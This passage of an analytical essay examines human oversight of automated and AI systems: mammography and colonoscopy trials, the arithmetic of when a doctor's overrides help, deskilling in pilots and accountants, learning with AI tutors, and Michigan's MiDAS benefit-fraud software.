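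*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not catch and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
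| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in that rate, which they narrowly did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI "reduced interval cancers", but it also quoted Gommers and colleagues as saying that the trial lacked the statistical power to show superiority.

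The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have surfaced later or would never have caused trouble. Finding them early could still be very useful. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours measuring 20 millimetres or less, and no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which most often leads to needless treatment. But as Sánchez notes, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. There is also a limit to what better reading can achieve. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers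 and saw nothing suspicious in 69% of them, even in hindsight.

Calling MASAI a trial of augmentation is a little misleading because, although the software helped the first reader, it also in effect replaced the second reader for more than nine scans in ten. This would be allowed under a rule that requires a doctor in every case, but not under a stricter rule that requires a person in every task. The stricter rule would have required more than 48,000 extra readings in Sweden, and the results show no sign that patients would have benefited. Gommers, in remarks published by the health-care publication AJMC, hopes the time saved will go to other clinical work and perhaps shorten waiting times, but a hospital could also use it to employ fewer radiologists.

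### Whether the doctor improves on the machine

MASAI compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not. It had no group in which the program worked alone, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed, but the callback figures give some indication. Radiologists called back only 2.1% of the women in the AI group, and 772 women had a false alarm. If the hospital had called back everyone with a score of 10, more than 3,300 women without a known cancer would have had one. So the radiologists contributed something valuable given how the developers had set the program, though developers who wanted it to work alone would presumably set it differently.

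Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, as most reading of medical images does. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

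These experiments used AI that is now old, but they give little reason to expect that better AI will solve the problem by itself. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks where adding a person made the results worse.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied why this happens by asking professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and an AI's estimates of how likely each disease was. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's estimates did not, on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

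Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes in using the AI's estimates. The radiologists gave the estimates too little weight relative to their own opinions, and they treated them as independent evidence although both they and the AI had looked at the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement should add little to her confidence. The researchers conclude that hospitals that can't correct these mistakes would usually do best to send each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist using AI.

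MASAI is encouraging because its designers considered how the score would affect the radiologist. Hernström and colleagues write that they wanted to "introduce a beneficial bias", so that radiologists would be more suspicious of high-risk scans and quicker to dismiss doubtful findings in low-risk ones. They compare their 29% increase in cancers found with increases of only 4% to 5% in two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to a single reader, and suggest that the difference may come from the software or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read. This is still a guess, since nobody has compared the two procedures directly using the same software.

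The update is less encouraging about open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of it, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Written cases leave out the work of questioning a patient, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the trial is weak evidence about a clinic in 2026. But it does show that doctors can get almost no benefit from a model that does well on the same cases. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks, but that one cannot infer from a model's accuracy that it will help doctors.

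### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and a trial in which a model's bad advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. He treats these results as early evidence because each comes from a small or single study. The opposite mistake is to override a machine that is right. The radiologists who gave the AI too little weight in the chest X-ray experiment were prone to this.

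It is hard to train doctors out of both accepting an AI's wrong answers and rejecting its correct ones. If a hospital warns its doctors about automation bias, they may override the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong.

A doctor who overrides an AI can add more errors than she fixes. Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans and gets 80 wrong. A doctor reviews them all and overrides the AI on 100. The AI was wrong on 30 of these and right on the other 70, so her changes raise the total number of errors from 80 to 120.

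errors after review = 80 − 30 + 70 = 120

The hospital has paid for 1,000 reviews and now has 50% more errors than before. It might not notice, because the doctor can point to 30 patients whose diagnosis she corrected, and few people look for the 70 whose correct diagnosis she changed to a wrong one.

With a yes-or-no question, every override either fixes an error or adds one. So review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. That sounds like a low bar for an expert, but it is a high one when the AI is seldom wrong. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Review helps if

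*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, *c* is 37.5% (30 of 80) and *s* is 7.6% (70 of 920). The doctor shows real skill, since she is about five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI gives 11.5 right answers for every wrong one, so she would have to be more than 11.5 times as likely to fix more errors than she adds. With a worse AI that made 200 errors, the same doctor would be useful, since she would fix 75 and add about 61. With a better AI that made only 20, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely. A software update that makes the AI more accurate can therefore turn a doctor from a good check into a net source of errors, even if her skill stays the same.

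The example counts all errors equally, which a hospital should not do. If the 30 errors she fixed were missed cancers and the 70 she added were unnecessary tests, her review would be worthwhile, leaving aside her time, as long as missing a cancer is more than two and a third times as bad as an unnecessary test. Most people would put the ratio far higher.

The inequality also suggests that a useful reviewer needs to know something the AI does not, such as the patient's history in the chest X-ray experiment, or at least to make different mistakes from the AI. She also needs to know which of her disagreements to act on. A hospital could help by recording how her past overrides turned out and asking for review only on the kinds of scan where her overrides were usually right.

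The radiologists in MASAI probably met the condition on the riskiest scans. They called back 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans had the extra-high flag, so they overruled the program on about 400 women. Even if all 82 or so interval cancers in the AI group had been among those 400, roughly four in five of the dismissals would have been right, at least until the next screening.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

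In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. Her *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The doctor still steers the camera, judges what the mark shows and removes the growth, so this is a much purer case of augmentation than MASAI.

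Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who get used to an AI system do worse without it. Four Polish centres had installed one in late 2021 for a separate trial, in which it was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while doctors were getting to know it. The 19 doctors were all very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

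Before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before it was introduced.

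The study compares two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search most carefully, and did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. The later group also contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that change does not explain the fall.

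The low detection rate with AI also makes it less certain that using AI caused the doctors' decline. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If their patients and skill had stayed the same, the Polish doctors should have reached about 36% with AI, but they reached 25.3%. Their loss of skill may have carried over to the examinations with AI, but it is also possible that fewer patients had anything to find, or that the system works less well in ordinary practice than in trials.

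Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The more dangerous findings did not become rarer. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before AI and eight after, though these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

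van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, nevertheless treat the change as real and discuss how hospitals should respond to it. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers were more cautious than some of their readers. They called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

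### Later studies from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was no better than their rate before it, so they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it.

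Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some alertness while using AI and recover it afterwards, which would be closer to a bad habit than a lost skill. Their trial has weaknesses too. Doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye, some of the beginners did very few examinations in the last phase, and the months of experience everyone had gained by then could have hidden a modest loss.

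A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because AI stayed in use alongside ordinary examinations. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal".

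*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the rooms with AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The differences are too large to put down to chance, but the study did not assign patients at random. If staff tended to send the more worrying cases to the rooms without AI, that would have produced the same pattern.

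On this evidence, nobody has shown that AI makes experienced doctors lose lasting skill. The Polish result is still worth taking seriously because there is a plausible way for it to happen. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If the AI does some of the searching, it has automated part of the doctor's task, even though she still performs the colonoscopy. Augmentation can deskill doctors in this way, and a rule that keeps a doctor in every case would not prevent it.

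### Keeping the reviewer good enough to review

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing some practice at one part of the work is not necessarily harmful. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on seeing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what she finds. They think this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

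These abilities matter even in a hospital where the AI never breaks down, because the doctor's review is meant to protect patients from the AI's mistakes, and she has to notice them without its help. In the example with 1,000 scans, suppose that working with the AI leaves her out of practice, so that she catches 20 of its 80 errors instead of 30, while still changing 70 correct answers to wrong ones. The total number of errors then rises from 120 to 130.

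The MASAI procedure may offer some protection against losing this skill, because a radiologist who has to finish her own reading before she sees the marks still practises searching the whole image. A colonoscopy system that marks growths as they come into view gives the doctor no chance to search unaided first. But the MASAI radiologists also did far fewer second readings, and Hernström and colleagues do not report whether the radiologists' unaided reading got worse.

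If the radiologists' reading without AI did get worse, the trial would have overstated the benefit of AI, because the same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. Budzyń and colleagues raise this problem with colonoscopy trials, where the comparison group may look bad because its doctors have got used to AI. Subtracting MASAI's interim results, which Sánchez also gives, from the final ones suggests that radiologists found about 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women in the group without AI in the last quarter of the trial, compared with 5.1 before. That is only seven or eight fewer cancers than the earlier rate would predict, so it could easily be chance. The possible decline would be worth checking in a trial with separate readers for each group.

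When doctors practise with the AI off during real examinations, they can also miss polyps that they would have found with it. This risk seems close to zero for experienced doctors in Norway, since AI did not help them find more polyps, but the less experienced doctors found far more with it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, also found a measurable benefit for junior doctors, although most of the additional adenomas were tiny. Less experienced doctors most need to practise alone, but their patients also have the most to lose when they do, which is a good reason to hold at least some of that practice in a simulator, as airlines do with pilots.

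## Airline pilots and an accounting firm: keeping a skill after the task is automated

The worry that people who supervise a machine will lose the ability to step in is much older than medical AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described it in process industries such as chemicals, where engineers had given routine control to computers and left operators to deal with whatever went wrong.

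### The ironies of automation

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Someone who used to adjust the process all day now mostly watches it. He takes over when something has failed, which is when the process is hardest to control, and by then he is out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but a rusty one overshoots, corrects himself, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own handling. He also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

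Watching does not keep him ready either. When very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can watch it attentively for only about half an hour. And if the company bought the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge also saw that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene least often. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If a company found that idea absurd, it had to provide a simulator instead. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training to teach general strategies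 for unfamiliar problems as well as set responses.

Aviation has tried both of her remedies.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation agency, BEA (2012), found that ice crystals had disrupted the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot's inputs destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for handling it, and they never realised that the aircraft had stalled, so they did not take the actions that could have saved it.

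The official findings suggest that the copilots had never been taught a skill they needed, although the crash is a standard example of pilots losing their skills to automation. BEA lists among the causes a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that BEA had already found in July 2011 that the copilots had received no such training, and had recommended it. Automation may still be partly to blame, since an airline can more easily leave out this training when the autopilot nearly always flies at that height.

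The pilots' lack of skill was not the only problem. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing problem and had begun to modify the probes, but had not yet modified the ones on this aircraft, and the European regulator had decided not to require the change. Better probes would probably have protected these passengers more cheaply than better-trained pilots.

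### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, into a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took the automation away piece by piece.

The pilots flew fairly well by hand. They mostly kept to their assigned course, height and speed with the autopilot off, and also with the flight director off (the display that tells a pilot which way to steer). Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both switched off. They did worst in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, and then only when they steered by hand while following the flight director. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when following it and 2 of 32 without it.

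The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. Casner and colleagues switched off the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it without the computer. Only one completed the task without a significant error.

| Part of the task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
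| --- | --- |
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to give up the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after giving up the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still work the old equipment, but they made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what came next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". A 1971 experiment had found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months, and American rules on recent experience reflect it. A pilot can still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

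Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. One failure, which resembled Flight 447's, made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of them had the problem under control after at most two stall warnings, while the other half set off between four and thirteen. When a single altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude.

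About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% without it, and those whose minds wandered more made more errors when they had to navigate for themselves. The researchers' explanation, which Bainbridge might have predicted, is that pilots may keep the skill if they follow along while the computer flies and lose it if they daydream. But with 16 people, the pattern could equally mean that inattentive pilots are worse at navigating regardless of what they do during automated flight. Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no similar group who had flown without automation, so they could only infer that skills had declined. The test was also harder than a real flight because the copilot had instructions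 not to help.

### Rules for keeping pilots in practice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets binding rules for simulator training but only gives advice on everyday flying. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. It expanded on this advice in a 2022 circular, *Flightpath Management*, which recommends that airlines give pilots chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights. The circular is advisory, so an airline may still choose the autopilot if it decides that this serves its passengers better.

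The simulator rule is stricter. Since March 2019, it has required airlines to train pilots to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable, recover from a full stall, and fly an instrument departure and arrival manually. The rule owes more to a February 2009 crash on approach to Buffalo, New York, than to Flight 447. The captain in the Buffalo crash responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, and Congress ordered better stall training the following year.

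It is hard to say how well this works, because Casner and colleagues tested their pilots before the simulator rule took effect, and airline crashes are too rare to show what effect one training rule had. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. This counts as manual flying, but Casner and colleagues think it probably does too little to keep pilots sharp at reading the instruments. It exercises manual control, which fades slowly, but does little for navigation. An airline's pilots could therefore log many hours of manual flying and still get little practice at the skills they are weakest in.

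Simulator sessions can also fail to give pilots practice in diagnosing a problem. The seven pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, though seven pilots is a tiny group. A pilot who knows that today's lesson is unreliable airspeed does not have to work out what is wrong, which is what Flight 447's crew could not do.

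Aviation therefore gives qualified support to the preservation approach. Pilots who had learned to handle an aircraft thoroughly kept much of that ability for years with little practice, although a machine did most of the flying. The support is weaker for diagnosis and navigation, and Casner and colleagues warn that any cut in early training in manual flying could invalidate their findings.

### An accounting firm that relied on its software

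*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes AccComp, its name for an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps other companies' books. No regulator required the firm to practise any skill. Part of its work is accounting for fixed assets such as machinery, vehicles and buildings. Accountants write off the cost of each asset over several years, but in Finland the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return. Somebody has to track the difference, because it becomes very hard to trace if it builds up unadjusted for years.

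In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did this automatically. It calculated the write-offs, filled in a form laid out like the tax office's own and drafted answers to questions that officials were likely to ask. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they sent them off without much scrutiny and rarely asked the program to explain its calculations, though it could. One recalled pasting the program's answers into her replies to the tax office. Another stopped listening in training sessions on changes in tax law because the supplier would update the program anyway.

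As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant the "key user", who went on outside courses and passed on what she or he had learned. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend such courses and never tested them. The accountants would have stayed more alert with a worse program, but this one did the work correctly, so nothing alarmed anyone. The tax office had fewer questions than before, and the accountants enjoyed their jobs more.

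In 2015 managers wanted all departments on the same software, so they replaced the old program with a company-wide system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, soon left. The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system but could not list everything they needed, because they did not know everything the old program had done. One accountant said the managers had left out the function that allocated the differences between accounts and tax, taking it for a "luxury feature".

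Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that nobody had allocated the differences for two years. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the errors, and one accountant, who had mainly done ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The team leader remembered "excruciating times". Neither paper gives the total cost to the firm.

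The accountants retaught themselves the work by studying the tax rules and the old program's manual, and by reconstructing its methods from past clients' records and spreadsheets. They solved difficult cases together and wrote instructions for their successors. This time the firm required outside courses. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence comes from interviews, mostly held after the event, and only four employees had lost the skill themselves. A badly planned change of software also caused some of the trouble. A careful inventory of the old program's functions would have revealed the missing one, even if every accountant had forgotten how to perform it.

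AccComp was not obviously wrong to let the skill go. It got at least seven years of nearly flawless reports for very little work, then had about two bad years. The accounting manager valued the regained know-how but said that doing this work by hand used up almost the whole profit margin. Once the staff had relearned the work, the firm began automating the repetitive parts again. It is harder to defend the accountants for continuing to sign reports they could no longer judge, when neither their clients nor their managers knew they had lost that ability.

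### People who never learn the skill

One of the accountants had never handled fixed assets by hand before the firm started using the program, so she had little skill to recover. Two experiments directly studied people in this position.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four sessions, a teacher explained a mathematics topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly divided the classes into three groups for the practice. One group had only books and notes. Another had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that answered whatever pupils asked. The third had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied this tutor with solutions and notes on common mistakes.

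During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, and pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had it. The tutor's guardrails therefore prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice produced no measurable gain in what pupils could do alone, so a school that looked only at homework would have overrated both tools.

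*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults learning at work. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial interest in finding harm. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know a particular library, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had to complete two tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution.

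Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had worked by hand averaged 67%, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who just let it write the code or fix the bugs tended to score below 40%. Others, who asked it to explain ideas or questioned it about the code it wrote until they understood, averaged 65% or more. But the programmers chose how to use it, and only a few used it in each way. The more curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

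Both experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, so they cannot show whether the gap lasts. People may catch up later, when they need to. The accountants did, but most of them had once known the work, and they had old records to learn from. A beginner whose AI wrote all her code has less knowledge or past work of her own to draw on, and because the code works, she may not realize she needs to catch up.

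A programmer who supervises an AI that writes code has to find the errors in it. If she learns the library with the assistant's help, she may be least prepared for this remaining part of her work. Bainbridge's later generation of operators has the same problem, but the programmer's develops within an afternoon.

### Which skills are worth keeping

People lose skills all the time and mostly don't regret it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend on a useful one. The cases suggest four reasons to keep up a skill after its task is automated.

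Aviation preserves manual flying skills as a *fallback*. A skill is worth keeping for emergencies if all three of these conditions hold: the machine may fail, the work cannot wait, and a person could do it in the time available. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut itself down if it can do so simply and at low cost. A reactor fault that develops within seconds requires an automatic response because no operator can act quickly enough. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, but its pilots may have time to take over. AccComp had months to find help and could buy in the skill from the old program's supplier. For work like this, it may be enough that someone in the country can still do it, as long as too many firms do not need that person at once.

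Reviewers, such as doctors who check an AI's readings, need only the part of the skill that lets them *judge the machine's output*. An accountant may not need to calculate every write-off quickly, but she needs to notice when a balance sheet is missing one. This need can end. If a reviewer's corrections add more mistakes than they remove, as can happen in medical imaging, training her to be slightly better may not be worthwhile.

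In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026), who write mainly about the military, think people will always have something to add. They argue that good judgement cannot be written down as rules, and that if it could, engineers would probably have built it into the machine. This argument is a little hasty, because present AI systems learn much that nobody wrote down as a rule. But they give a good example. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and miss a reason not to attack him. Somebody who is supposed to notice such reasons needs practice at making decisions, and cannot get it by approving a list of targets.

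*Training successors* matters only if one of the other grounds applies, since there is no point in teaching a skill nobody will need. But it affects how many people have to keep the skill. AccComp concentrated its knowledge in one employee and lost most of it when that person resigned. Training successors also affects what work beginners do. The Turkish pupils and the programmers needed to struggle with problems a machine could already solve, so an employer who wants experts in ten years has to leave some automatable tasks with people who do them slowly. To choose those tasks, the employer needs some idea of how much of an expert's knowledge nobody has managed to write down. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a score for this.

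Finally, people may *value a skill in itself*. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual, presumably in part because the operators wanted to be good at something. But one should ask workers before preserving a skill for their sake. AccComp's accountants were glad to be rid of theirs and pleaded to have the automation back. In school mathematics, however, understanding is much of the purpose, so a correct answer that a pupil cannot explain is worth little.

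These reasons for keeping a skill apply more often to parts of it than to the whole. Airline pilots may never again need to tune a radio beacon, but they will need to know where they are when the display is wrong. Old-fashioned navigation might be one way to practise that.

### Who pays for practice

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, calls cost-effective upkeep a problem that has plagued system developers for decades, especially in the military, where soldiers must be ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Armies can spend public money on this. A firm will compare what the practice costs with what it is likely to save. Let *u* be the yearly cost of upkeep and *p* the chance, in any year, of having to work without the machine. Let *A* be the loss if the skill has gone by then, and *B* the smaller loss if people have kept it. Upkeep pays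 if

*u* < *p* × (*A* − *B*)

Suppose practice takes 20 working days a year, and losing the software would mean 400 days of repairs and relearning without the skill but 100 with it. Practice is worthwhile if the chance of losing the software is one in ten each year, because it then saves an average of 30 days a year, but not if the chance is one in twenty, because it then saves only 15.

The formula puts Bainbridge's last irony in economic terms. As a machine becomes more reliable, *u* rises because people get less practice at work, and *p* falls. Employers therefore have the least reason to pay for training the operators who need it most. AccComp's managers seem to have drifted into this position without making the calculation.

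A firm also counts only its own losses. In aviation, *A* can include hundreds of deaths, which justify a lot of practice even when failures are very rare, but an airline might not weigh those deaths fully against the cost of simulators without regulation. A binding rule makes its competitors pay too, and passengers cover much of the cost in their fares. A professional body could set a similar rule for accountants, such as preparing one report a year by hand. Clients would pay slightly more, but whoever signed the figures would understand them.

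Beginners' practice is harder to finance, because an employer who pays a junior programmer to learn slowly may lose her to a rival who let AI do that work and spent the savings on her salary. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the assistant saved only about two minutes compared with learning by hand. Agents that can finish the job unaided save more time each year, so employers increasingly seem to have to choose between getting a task done now and training someone to do it well later. Beginners will probably have to do some of their learning in their own time, which will be hardest for those with the least money. Schools, professional bodies or the state could pay instead, as they already do for much of a surgeon's training.

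## Benefit claims, credit scores and dismissals: the right to a human decision

People accused of benefit fraud, refused a loan or dismissed by software have usually never seen the system that decided their case and cannot influence how well its operators know their work, so they depend on legal rights. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have been adding a right to have a human make or confirm the decision. Fraud cases at Michigan's unemployment agency offer some evidence on whether this helps, because software alone decided many of them while staff took part in others.

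### How Michigan accused people of fraud

In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its benefits. The most detailed account of the system's steps is in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in a lawsuit by people the agency had accused. At that stage the court had to assume that their allegations were true, and later evidence was more favorable to the agency.

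According to the lawsuit, MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and other agencies, going back up to six years. It flagged any discrepancy without checking whether the employer had made the mistake. One of its checks, "income spreading", divided a person's earnings for a quarter equally among the weeks, which was bound to lead to accusations against honest people. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven, the software would credit her with $500 in every week and treat all seven reports as lies.

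It then sent a questionnaire to her account on the agency's website and gave her ten days to answer. Many of the accused had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to log in. The form asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had thought she was entitled to benefits, with options such as "I needed the money". It did not tell her what she was suspected of. Certain answers, or a failure to respond, led automatically to a finding of deliberate fraud.

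Claimants had to repay the benefits in question plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest. They had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. According to the trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, the process could also end in criminal prosecution. The plaintiffs claimed that most people learned of the finding only after the 30 days had passed, and that more than 90% of calls to the agency's help line went unanswered.

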